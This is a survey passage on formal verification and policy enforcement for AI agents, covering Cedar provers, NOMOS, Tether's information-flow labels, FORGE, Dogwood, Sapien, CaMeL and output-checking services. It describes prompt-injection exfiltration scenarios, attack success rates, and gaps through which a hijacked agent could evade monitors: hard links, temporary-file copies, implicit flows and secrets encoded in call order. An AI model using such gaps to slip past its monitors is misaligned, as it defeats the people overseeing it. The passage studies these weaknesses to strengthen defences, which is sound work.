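Policies for long-running agents must be compared repeatedly, because an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another permission. Watson (2026) argues in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* that permission review fails at the scale at which agents work. Watson writes about OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. A supervisor in each sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy, and NVIDIA says it can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface.

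OpenShell's policy prover uses the solver Z3 to check whether the permissions that a policy grants stay within boundaries set by the operator. This is a containment query. Let x be a network action, described by the program that makes the request, the host, the method, the path and similar details. The prover looks for an action that the proposed permissions allow and the approved ones do not:

```
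∃ x . proposed(x) ∧ ¬approved(x)
```

Suppose the operator has approved reading anything in the shop's order system, and the agent proposes a permission to send any request to addresses that begin with `/orders/`. The solver could return a request to delete `/orders/7141`, from which the reviewer could see exactly what is wrong. If the agent had proposed a permission only to read those addresses, the query would have no solution, and the system could grant the permission without asking anyone.

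The formula is the same as for the discount, but there the administrator compared each version with the one before it, so a series of small extensions could have added up to something nobody wanted. Here the approved set stays fixed, and every proposal has to fit inside it.

A contained permission may still be broader than the task requires. An agent that needed one file could request a whole folder, and the query would still have no solution if the folder lay inside the boundary. The proof also covers only the permissions the formula models. An experimental version of the prover did not model deny rules, query parameters or calls to tool servers, and it reported them as unsupported instead of treating them as safe.

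OpenShell is moving to Cedar. One reason, according to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), is that policy comparison in Cedar is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether one policy allows more than another. Google's tool, by contrast, reports some questions as inconclusive, for example when the answer depends on a custom function it cannot translate.

### Checks without a solver

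*NOMOS* challenges the assumption that model-written rules need a solver at all. Its method depends on preparation by a person, who writes a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", and the code that evaluates each one. Two tables record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads. The software then turns a written policy into rules in four passes:

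1. *Parse* splits the policy document into clauses.
2. *Extract* uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules that block certain tools under a condition from the vocabulary. It runs five times, and a majority vote later removes candidates that appear in too few runs.
3. *Resolve* compares each candidate with the tools' descriptions and the two tables, and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
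4. *Materialize* writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For an airline agent, the model produced 79 candidate rules, of which 36.7% had structural defects: they named real tools but could not work as written. For a retail agent, it produced 53 candidates, of which 13.2% had such defects. One airline candidate required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only look things up or calculate, including the one that checks a flight's status. Others referred to an argument that the tool did not have. After the candidates were repaired and voted on, and many duplicates were merged, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

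The checks are simple. One repairs the retail rule that blocked even the authentication tools until the user had authenticated. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks and E is the set that can satisfy its condition, the check replaces T with T \ E, so the authentication tools stay available. Set comparisons like this take milliseconds. In a separate run without any of the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

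In simulated customer-service conversations, the finished rules reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The scores came from a separate set of handwritten rules, not the compiled rules being tested. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353, but the number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so almost all of the reduction was in violations. The share of conversations that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

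*NOMOS* concludes that finding every class of structural defect seen in these two policies required no prover, solver or language model. That is good evidence for starting with simple checks, especially since VeriGuard needs a formal contract for each policy. But the result depends on the narrow rule format. A condition in *NOMOS* is a name, and the checks never look at the code behind it. Comparing sets of tools would not find the fault in AWS's discount rule for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" units, because that fault is inside the condition. The authentication check also looks at one rule at a time, so it misses cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs.

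Both approaches would miss some wrong rules. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check. It would also pass a solver's test for rules that allow everything or nothing, because it blocks some requests and not others. The researchers found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

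Such a mistake can also survive testing. For example, an airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule also blocked cabin changes. The handwritten rules used for scoring contained the same mistake, so the violation rates did not reveal it.

Omissions are even harder to spot, because checking the existing rules for faults cannot reveal that a rule is missing. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules did not cover. One of these clauses concerned where a refund may go.

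### Writing down what the policy must allow and deny

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, addresses omissions by fixing a target before anyone writes the policy. The target consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that the policy must stay inside. If L contains the requests in the floors and U those that the ceilings allow, the policy is acceptable when

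```
L ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ U
```

Floors and ceilings are also Cedar policies, so each requirement becomes a containment query like OpenShell's. For the shop, a ceiling would exclude refunds above the price. A floor would require the policy to allow a full refund on an order with no previous refunds, which would rule out a policy that denies everything.

A language model breaks the written requirements into short conditions, each linked to its source sentence. A person or another model approves the conditions one at a time, and the software calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved ones. A model then writes the policy. If a check fails, the solver's counterexample goes back to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules.

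Vatsa and colleagues illustrate this with a musician's album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they removed the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a request by the producer to download an embargoed track, and the system prompted the model to tighten its conditions.

The researchers also tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy they had produced separately. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed all their checks but were still wrong, because their targets were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied.

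The improvement probably comes more from the target than from the search for a policy that meets it. Vatsa and colleagues note that anyone could combine the calculated floors into a policy that passes every check. Breaking the requirements into small pieces and reviewing each one makes their meaning explicit, but the remaining errors also occurred in this step. The evaluation did not test the version with human reviewers, so it is not known how many of those errors people would catch.

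Another option is to prove that the rules satisfy a few fixed safety statements instead of a complete target. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. Z3 then searches for a case that the rules allow and a safety statement forbids. The rules go into use only if Z3 finds none and an administrator confirms them. This requires less specification than AutoCedar, but it catches only what the safety statements cover. The rules also work on a summary of each tool call. While the agent runs, a language model fills in parts of that summary, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the summary is wrong, a proved rule can still give the wrong answer.

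### Correct rules that stop useful work

A policy can satisfy every safety statement by allowing very little. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) show how easily an evaluation can miss this. They translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. One checker looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether the rules match the original text.

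They tested the method on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records, using a written policy of 88 rules. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The new Cedar policy covered more of the 88 and blocked 94 to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. But most of those runs involved ordinary tasks, not attacks. In one group, the policy blocked all 89 ordinary runs that included a change.

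Many of the blocked runs may have broken the written policy. The rules requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation each fired 416 times. But a policy that denied every change would have scored 100%. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not how many tasks an agent could still complete. They warn that developers may switch off protection that interferes too often. With a floor like AutoCedar's, developers could at least prove that some changes remain possible.

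*NOMOS* did measure the cost on a prompt-injection benchmark. The benchmark has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed without attacks, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
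| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In all four settings, the main rule lets the agent act only on targets the user has named, such as a payee, a channel or a web address. The banking version also allows anyone the customer has dealt with before. That suits banking, where most payments go to such people, although the gate still let the agent divert a few injected payments to a known payee. In Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading Bob's message, which is also how it would find an attacker's link. The user named neither link, so the rule blocks both. A solver could prove that the rule does what its author intended, but the gate would need more information about where each link came from to let the agent open Bob's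 link and not the attacker's.

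## The case for tracking data across many calls

A rule that checks one call at a time can't depend on how the agent got Bob's link. Some researchers therefore think the most valuable properties to prove are those of the whole run, such as where data has gone or which permissions earlier calls have used up.

A series of calls can also do harm when each call looks harmless alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to email a summary of a vendor's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive file and sends an email. Each of these calls has legitimate uses, so a policy for single calls might well permit all three. The refund agent has a similar weakness, because it is allowed to look up any order and email any customer,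 so it could send one customer's address to another.

### The same command, first allowed and then denied

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which the right answer to a command changes during the run. Tether is Google DeepMind's monitor for agents that use a shell. In the example, an agent may read an inventory of the company's servers, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent may also upload status reports to an outside site. It proposes three commands:

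1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to the site.
2. Copy the inventory, `data/servers.csv`, over `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to the site.

The first and third commands are identical, but the third would send out the inventory.

To tell them apart, Tether gives each file an information-flow label, a tag that follows the data when a command copies or combines it. Labels have an order, in which a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a. The join a ⊔ b is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both a and b. One of Tether's sample policies has four levels:

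```
Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret
Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive
```

On a single scale like this, the join is the higher of the two levels. The sample policy also has a second scale, Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, and compares labels part by part. The inventory is labeled (Sensitive, Trusted), and a web page might be labeled (Public, Untrusted). Neither label is above the other. Their join is (Sensitive, Untrusted), so a file that combines the two is subject to both sets of restrictions.

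Tether stores a label σ(f) for the contents of each file f, and a label T for the agent's context, the text the model has seen so far. Three of its update rules are:

```
read(f):      T′ = T ⊔ σ(f)
write(f):     σ′(f) = σ(f) ⊔ T
copy(f, g):   σ′(g) = σ(f) ⊔ loc(g)
```

Reading a file can only raise the label of the context. A write adds T to the file's label, because the new text may come from anything the model has seen and some of the old text may remain. A copy does not add T, because the data goes from one file to the other without passing through the model. It replaces the destination file's old label, because it overwrites the old contents. The term loc(g) is a label for the folder that holds g, and here it is Public.

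The policy in the example allows an upload of f only if σ(f) ⊑ Public. The report's label then changes as follows:

| Step | Action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

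The agent could try to hide the inventory by copying it to a temporary file first, but each copy keeps the label, so the same rule works for any number of copies. If the agent instead overwrote the report with a public template, the report's label would return to Public and the upload could go ahead.

Reading the inventory restricts the agent more than copying it does. If the agent prints the file to the screen, T becomes Sensitive. A fuller version of the upload rule checks T ⊔ σ(f), since the agent could include something it has read in the request. Under that rule, an agent that has read the inventory can no longer upload even an unrelated public report, except to an approved host. The company wanted to allow both the reading and the uploads, but the agent would have to upload first.

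### Finding out what a command does

These rules need to know which files a command reads and writes, and the text of a shell command is an unreliable guide. Tether therefore runs the command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files.
2. A tracer records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
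3. A component called Isolate translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. The policy engine checks the actions. If it allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Isolate bases its reports on which files each process has read. If a process writes to a file without having read any other file, Isolate reports a write. If the process has read one other file, Isolate reports a copy, and if it has read several, Isolate reports a combination of them. If the process prints to the screen, Isolate reports that the agent has read every file the process read.

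This deliberately overstates the flow of data. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes the time of day to `b.txt`, Isolate treats `b.txt` as containing data from `a.txt`. Such mistakes block harmless work, but if Isolate missed a flow, the inventory could leak.

No one has proved that Isolate misses nothing. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, then carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method. One test might pass a file through three programs in a row instead of using the copy command. They also had an agent attack the monitor and found gaps, including untracked hard links (second names for the same file). After three rounds of fixes, the share of attacks that succeeded in this test fell from 40% to zero. The trusted base still contains Isolate, the proxy, the disposable layer and the operating system's kernel.

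### What Lean proves about Tether's policies

Tether's policy language is part of Lean, so the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs use. The first group of proofs is about the language itself. A policy can *require* other policies, in which case it allows an action only if its own rules and all the required policies allow it. For example, a company could make every team's policy require one against uploading secrets, and let each team add its own rules. The proofs show that if a required policy denies an action, the combined policy denies it too, whatever else a team adds. They also show that no additional rule can reverse another rule's denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

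These results hold for every policy, including bad ones. For the policy in their experiments, which has 24 rules and many exemptions, Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants:

- Secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without any.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain extra privileges.
- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exemptions.
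- After seeing such data, it cannot change any protected file outside the caches.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
- No data reaches a blocked host.
- If a task lists the hosts it needs, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

The invariants hold for runs of any length. The first, that T never reaches Secret, follows by induction. Only two of the 11 actions can change T: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy allows them only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. If T is also at most Sensitive before the action, then Sensitive is at least as restrictive as both labels. Their join, which becomes the new T, is the least restrictive such label, so it can't be higher than Sensitive.

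That argument covers only labels, so a secret could still reach the context if its label were lost. The theorem therefore also tracks the original data, independently of its labels, and shows that none of it reaches the context.

A language model writes these proofs and Lean checks them. If an invariant is false, the model looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it. On two coding benchmarks, Tether with this policy blocked every attack whose actions it could trace. But the theorems take the abstract actions and the starting labels as given. If someone labels the inventory Public, every proof still holds and the agent may upload it.

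### Conditions on earlier calls

Labels are one way to summarise a run. Another is to store the calls themselves and let rules refer to them. AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that does this, in August 2026. It extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, and AWS's agent service already supports it. A shop could use it to allow a refund only on an order that the agent has looked up in the past hour:

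```
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundOrder", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"LookUpOrder"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.orderId: context.input.orderId
  }
};
```

The order number in the refund request has to match one that the lookup tool returned, so the agent can't make one up. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a similar rule for bank transfers. It also has rules that cap the number of calls or the total amount within a period, and a rule that makes each approval valid for a single transfer by requiring that no transfer has completed *since* the latest approval.

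Such rules are easy to get wrong because a call produces one event when the agent makes the request and another when the tool responds. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero, so it allows all three transfers. If it adds up requests, the total reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, so it denies that one.

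Counting requests can also give the wrong result. AWS also describes a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one. If that rule checked requests, each transfer would match its own request and the gate would deny every transfer. The rule therefore has to check responses, and so does the rule for single-use approvals. But then two transfers that arrive together after one approval would both pass, since neither has completed. An agent making parallel calls could cause this without any attacker.

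The history is also short. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition covers only the current session and at most 24 hours, and each policy can have at most three temporal operators. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets every count. A customer may also come back a week later, when the condition no longer covers the earlier refund. The shop should therefore check its limit of one refund per order against the refund mark in the database.

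Dogwood could also handle the uploaded report, with a rule that denies the upload if an earlier call copied the inventory over the report. The rule would need another condition for each temporary file the agent used along the way. Sistla and colleagues criticise event histories because each rule covers a fixed number of steps, while a label covers any number.

InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A team that adopted the lookup rule above could no longer use Cedar's solver to compare two versions of its policy.

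### Earlier events and actual causes

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, removes the limit on the number of steps. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules in which a rule can refer to itself. The symbol `:-` means "if":

```
Secret(e)  :- SensitiveInput(e)
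Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d)
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a)
```

The second rule passes the property "Secret" along any number of edges, and a similar pair of rules does the same for "Untrusted". In the vendor document example, the email depends on both the document and the sensitive file, so the last rule denies it. A Datalog query always terminates on a finite set of facts, which makes Datalog suitable for deciding whether to allow each call as it arrives.

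A graph of causes is more precise than a list of past events when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a sensitive file while another sends an unrelated newsletter, a rule based only on time might block the newsletter, even though no path in the graph connects the two. The graph can also be used to check approvals. In tests on a five-agent system that studies drug side effects, the agents made 40 unapproved requests for restricted data across 15 trials. FORGE's policy required a fresh approval for each agent session, and none of these requests went through.

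For a single agent, tracking what caused a message is mostly the same as tracking what came before it. Nobody can tell which parts of its context a model used, so FORGE assumes that each message depends on all the earlier ones the agent received. Once the agent has read an untrusted page, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy based on labels then blocks most useful work.

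Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. They used FORGE to enforce two policies on the same agent. The label policy forbade sending confidential data to unauthorised destinations, and forbade consequential calls once untrusted text was in the context. The provenance policy checked whether the user had asked for each call's effect and where the call's target came from. All three runs below also used a separate defence that comes with the benchmark, which shows the agent the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

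| Policy | Legitimate tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance of each call | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy stopped nearly as many attacks and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. It still kept the agent from finishing a fifth of the tasks, and it requires much more detailed rules.

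Shivakumar and colleagues show how detailed these rules can become. In one of their examples, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice. A label can ensure that the text is public, but not that it comes from the report, so their system, Agenra, also requires the email's body to come from the tool that removes the private fields. Identical text from another tool does not qualify. The recipient must match the address that a particular directory lookup returned, and if a later lookup returns a different address, the gate stops accepting either. The first version still let the agent pass an attacker's text through the field-removing tool and send the result. Another rule, about the tool's input, closed this gap.

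Besides complete mediation, FORGE's guarantee requires a graph that contains every relevant dependency, because a missing edge can hide the connection a rule is meant to detect. Unlike Tether's rules, FORGE's policies lack machine-checked proofs that hold for runs of any length.

### Policies for a single task

All the policies described so far are fixed before the user makes a request. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed policies suit an agent with one job, but not a general assistant. For example, an assistant should send money if the user asks it to refund a friend, but not if the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. In their system, built at Google, a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a web page or email cannot influence the initial policy.

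A Sapien policy is a pattern that the sequence of calls must follow. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to refund order 7141. The policy could be:

```
look_up(order=7141)@found . refund(order=7141, amount=PREDICATE(within_price))

def within_price(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= found.result["price"]
```

The dot means "and then", and `@found` stores the result of the lookup for later checks. The agent can't issue the refund before the lookup, refund a different order or refund more than the price. It can't issue a second refund because the pattern contains only one. Other operators allow choices, repetition and subtasks whose steps may interleave. The enforcer tracks every position in the pattern that fits the calls so far, together with the stored results. It denies any call that none of these positions allows.

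Some tasks become clear only after the agent starts work, for example when the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list. The policy can then leave a gap, which the policy-writing model fills once the agent has fetched the list. This is reasonable only if the user controls the list, since anyone who can edit it can write part of the policy. Sapien also trusts the user's request. That fits a personal assistant better than a shop's refund agent, whose requests come from customers who may be lying.

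Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their tests of the policies that an attacker already controlled the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of permitted calls could achieve its goal. On AgentDojo, the policies blocked 93 to 95% of attacks, depending on the model. On a benchmark with longer tasks, where the attacks used tools the task itself needed, they blocked 62 to 85%. Simple lists of permitted tools blocked only 22 to 35% of the attacks in the same comparison.

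But Sapien's flexibility makes proof difficult. Its conditions are ordinary Python functions, which are easy for a language model to write but much harder than Cedar's conditions to analyse for all inputs. No person reviews the policy before it takes effect, so the deterministic enforcement applies whatever the model wrote, even if it is wrong.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which fixes the agent's steps more firmly. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Untrusted text can therefore change a value in the program but cannot add a step. In the Slack example, the program would find the link in Bob's message, open it, summarise the article and send the summary to the team. An instruction hidden in the article could not add a payment,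 although it could still distort the summary.

The separation doesn't guarantee that the link itself is safe. If an attacker can post in the channel, the program may pick up the attacker's link while following its plan exactly. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this before each tool call. Tiffany and colleagues point out that CaMeL's program has to carry out the task, whereas a Sapien policy lets the agent choose among many permitted ways to do it. An agent may need that freedom when it runs into an unexpected obstacle.

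### Permissions that run out

History also matters when a call uses up a permission. In Cedar, adding a permit rule can only widen what a policy allows. Shivakumar and colleagues show that this no longer holds once permissions have limits.

In their example, a task involves deleting A and B once each. The gate goes through an ordered list of permissions and charges each call to the first one that matches and has uses left. Someone then widens the first permission so that it covers A as well as B:

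| | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| First permission | Delete B, once | Delete A or B, once |
| Second permission | Delete A, once | Delete A, once |
| The agent deletes A, then B | Both succeed | B fails |
| The agent deletes A, then A again | The second deletion fails | Both succeed |

After the change, the first deletion of A uses up the wider permission, and the remaining permission covers only A. Widening the permission has therefore blocked a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. If the permissions were for refunds, the shop could refuse a valid refund on one order and pay twice on another.

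Ordinary checks miss this problem. Comparing calls one at a time reveals no problem, because the new permissions still allow every deletion that the old ones did. A test that deletes B and then A also succeeds.

A better rule for choosing which permission a call uses up would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of A or B, and another allows a single deletion of A or C. The agent deletes A. If the gate counts this deletion against the first permission, a later deletion of B will fail, and if it counts it against the second, a later deletion of C will fail. The gate has to choose when A is deleted, before the agent's later calls are known.

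Agenra therefore checks each change to the permissions for lost workflows. It looks for a simulation, a relation R between the usage counters under the old permissions (u) and under the new ones (v), with two properties:

```
(S1)  R(u₀, v₀)
(S2)  if R(u, v) and the old permissions accept a call and move u to u′,
      then the new permissions accept the same call and move v to some v′,
      where R(u′, v′)
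```

These conditions work like R1 and R2 in Moon and Varshney's proof, and the same kind of induction shows that every sequence of calls that worked before still works, whatever its length. A Python program proposes the relation and Lean checks it.

In the example, no such relation exists. After the agent deletes A, the old permissions still accept one deletion of B, while the new ones accept only a deletion of A, so S2 fails.

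Three kinds of change don't need a search for a relation because their form guarantees one: raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping two permissions that never match the same call. Shivakumar and colleagues tried both methods on 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence of calls and found that 21 changes preserved all the old workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all of the 21 and none of the 30. Of the 21, 16 had one of the three forms and 5 needed a simulation.

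The result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the changes themselves and the lists were short. The method could also reject a harmless change, although it didn't do so here. Agenra also certified a real change, in which an app builder called Dyad raised its limit on free messages from five to ten. However, Dyad gives back the allowance when a message fails and resets it after a time. Agenra's model does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one period.

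Preserving workflows also doesn't guarantee safety. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old workflow but lets the agent delete A twice. Two of the five changes that needed a simulation broke the separate safety rules.

### What tracking cannot catch

No method can determine exactly how data moves through every program, so a monitor that catches every flow must also count some that never happened. For example, searching all files for one word opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether then treats the secret files as read and blocks much of what the agent does next. Because attacks are rare, most blocked runs will be harmless even if the error rate is low. If one run in a thousand is an attack and the monitor wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it blocks about 50 harmless runs for every attack.

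Labels that only rise would eventually make an agent useless, so most systems need a way to lower them. In Agenra, the tool that removes private fields marks its output as Public. The proofs assume that the tool removes every private field. If it misses one, the private data gets a Public label and the agent may send it.

Other gaps would remain even if the monitor tracked data perfectly. Suppose a script reads the server inventory and deletes a public file if the inventory lists a certain server. The next command uploads that file if it still exists. If the only rule is the upload rule from Tether's example, the monitor observes either an upload of a public file or no upload, and neither breaks the rule. But someone watching the site learns whether the company has that server. Detecting the leak would require comparing several runs, and the monitor observes only one. Tiffany and colleagues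 acknowledge that a hijacked agent could similarly encode a secret in the order of its permitted calls.

A monitor that can only deny calls also can't enforce liveness properties, so it can't help if a prompt injection persuades the refund agent to stop working. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can cause some actions as well as suppress others. It uses the family of logic on which Dogwood is based, and shows that the actions an enforcer can cause or suppress determine which policies it can enforce. In the shop, such an enforcer could pass an overdue refund request to a member of staff without waiting for the agent.

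Finally, a label describes where a text came from, not what it means. An agent can follow every data-flow rule and still make a harmful change to a source file that it has permission to edit. The refund agent can write an email that contains only the customer's own data but promises a refund that the shop has refused.

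## The case for verifying outputs and the model

An agent that may email a customer about an order can promise a refund the shop has refused without breaking any rule about tool calls. An, Bayless and colleagues give a similar example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*: an airline chatbot that helps customer service staff with refund rules. If it wrongly tells them that a customer qualifies for a refund, the airline could face legal claims. Advice and generated code can also do harm outside the system, when someone follows the advice or runs the code. Gates do not address these harms. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their proofs, and *NOMOS* excludes policies about what an agent may say. Some researchers therefore want to verify the text itself, or the model that generates it.

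### What a filter can check exactly

An output filter can exactly enforce any rule that a program can always decide from the characters of a text. The shop might send an email e only under these conditions:

```
send(e)  ⇔  wellFormed(e)
            ∧ links(e) ⊆ Permitted
            ∧ no s ∈ Secrets occurs in e
```

The email must have the right format, link only to permitted addresses and contain no known secret. All three conditions are easy to compute, and an engineer could prove that the filter applies them correctly to every email. But the proof is only about characters, so if the list of secrets holds a card number as 16 digits, an email that spells the number out in words will pass. The `links` function also has to find every link that the customer's email program would make clickable.

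*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies which rules allow a perfect filter, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. That algorithm can serve as the filter. Conversely, given a perfect filter, one can decide whether a text breaks the rule by searching through prompts and random seeds until a pair makes the model produce that text, then checking whether the filter blocks it. A perfect filter is therefore possible for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would do something harmful when run.

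The theorem does not set a minimum error rate for filters in practice, and the obstacle disappears in principle if outputs have a maximum length. A filter can also block every forbidden output if its owner accepts that it will block some permitted ones. Where exactness matters, Amer and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them, which is an argument for the gate.

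Truthfulness and manipulation are harder still, because neither has an agreed formal definition. No database records whether the jug arrived broken. Whether an email pressures a customer into dropping a fair claim depends on its tone, what it leaves out and who reads it. Engineers can substitute a measure that a program can compute, such as a classifier's score for toxic language, but any proof then applies only to that score, not to truthfulness or manipulation.

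### Checking an answer against a rule book

Many answers only have to agree with a company's own written rules, and this agreement can be formally checked once both are translated into logic. AWS has sold such a check, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules".

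The first stage takes place before any customer writes in. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules, which people can then review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the chatbot asserted). A solver compares the translations and, by default, gives a verdict only if all three mean the same. Writing M for the company's rules and ⊨ for "guarantees", the main verdicts are:

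```
Valid         M ∧ P ⊨ C
Invalid       M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C
Satisfiable   M ∧ P guarantees neither C nor ¬C
Impossible    M ⊨ ¬P
```

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The low-season fee is $37.50. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75. But visitors may also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits caps the discount at 25%, which raises the fee before tax to $38.125. The visitor can pay $15 of that with credits that cost $9, which brings the total after tax to $35.34. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable" along with this scenario. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

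The guarantee covers only the steps after translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* acknowledges that translation may contain errors, while the solver's step is sound. If nobody has told the system to convert years of service into months, it may translate "2 years" into the wrong number or omit the number. Translation can also omit other parts of an answer. In AWS's example, a student writes that they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid", and the only warning is a separate list of phrases that the system could not translate.

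An and colleagues measured the service's errors on questions about policy documents whose formal versions nobody had corrected by hand. The service approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, which they report as 99.4% soundness. That figure divides wrong approvals by all decisions, so a filter that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, and it approved just 14.9% of the correct answers. The logic made approvals somewhat more reliable but much rarer than those of an ordinary language-model judge that voted three times on the same task. The judge approved 32.4% of the correct answers, and 7.6% of its approvals were wrong.

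Human review of the translated rules helps. For an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals in a set of 62 tests. One fault arose because an exception to a rule appeared in another part of the document. The translated rules gave no refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but gave one to passengers who were denied boarding. The conflict came to light when the solver reported that no passenger could be denied boarding.

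Agreement among translators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several models can misread a requirement in the same way. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested this on security requirements at AWS. In 5 of 20 cases that experts judged, the formula with the most votes was unsafe to enforce. They propose looking for a formula that is at least as strict as the requirement, rather than for the one correct formula.

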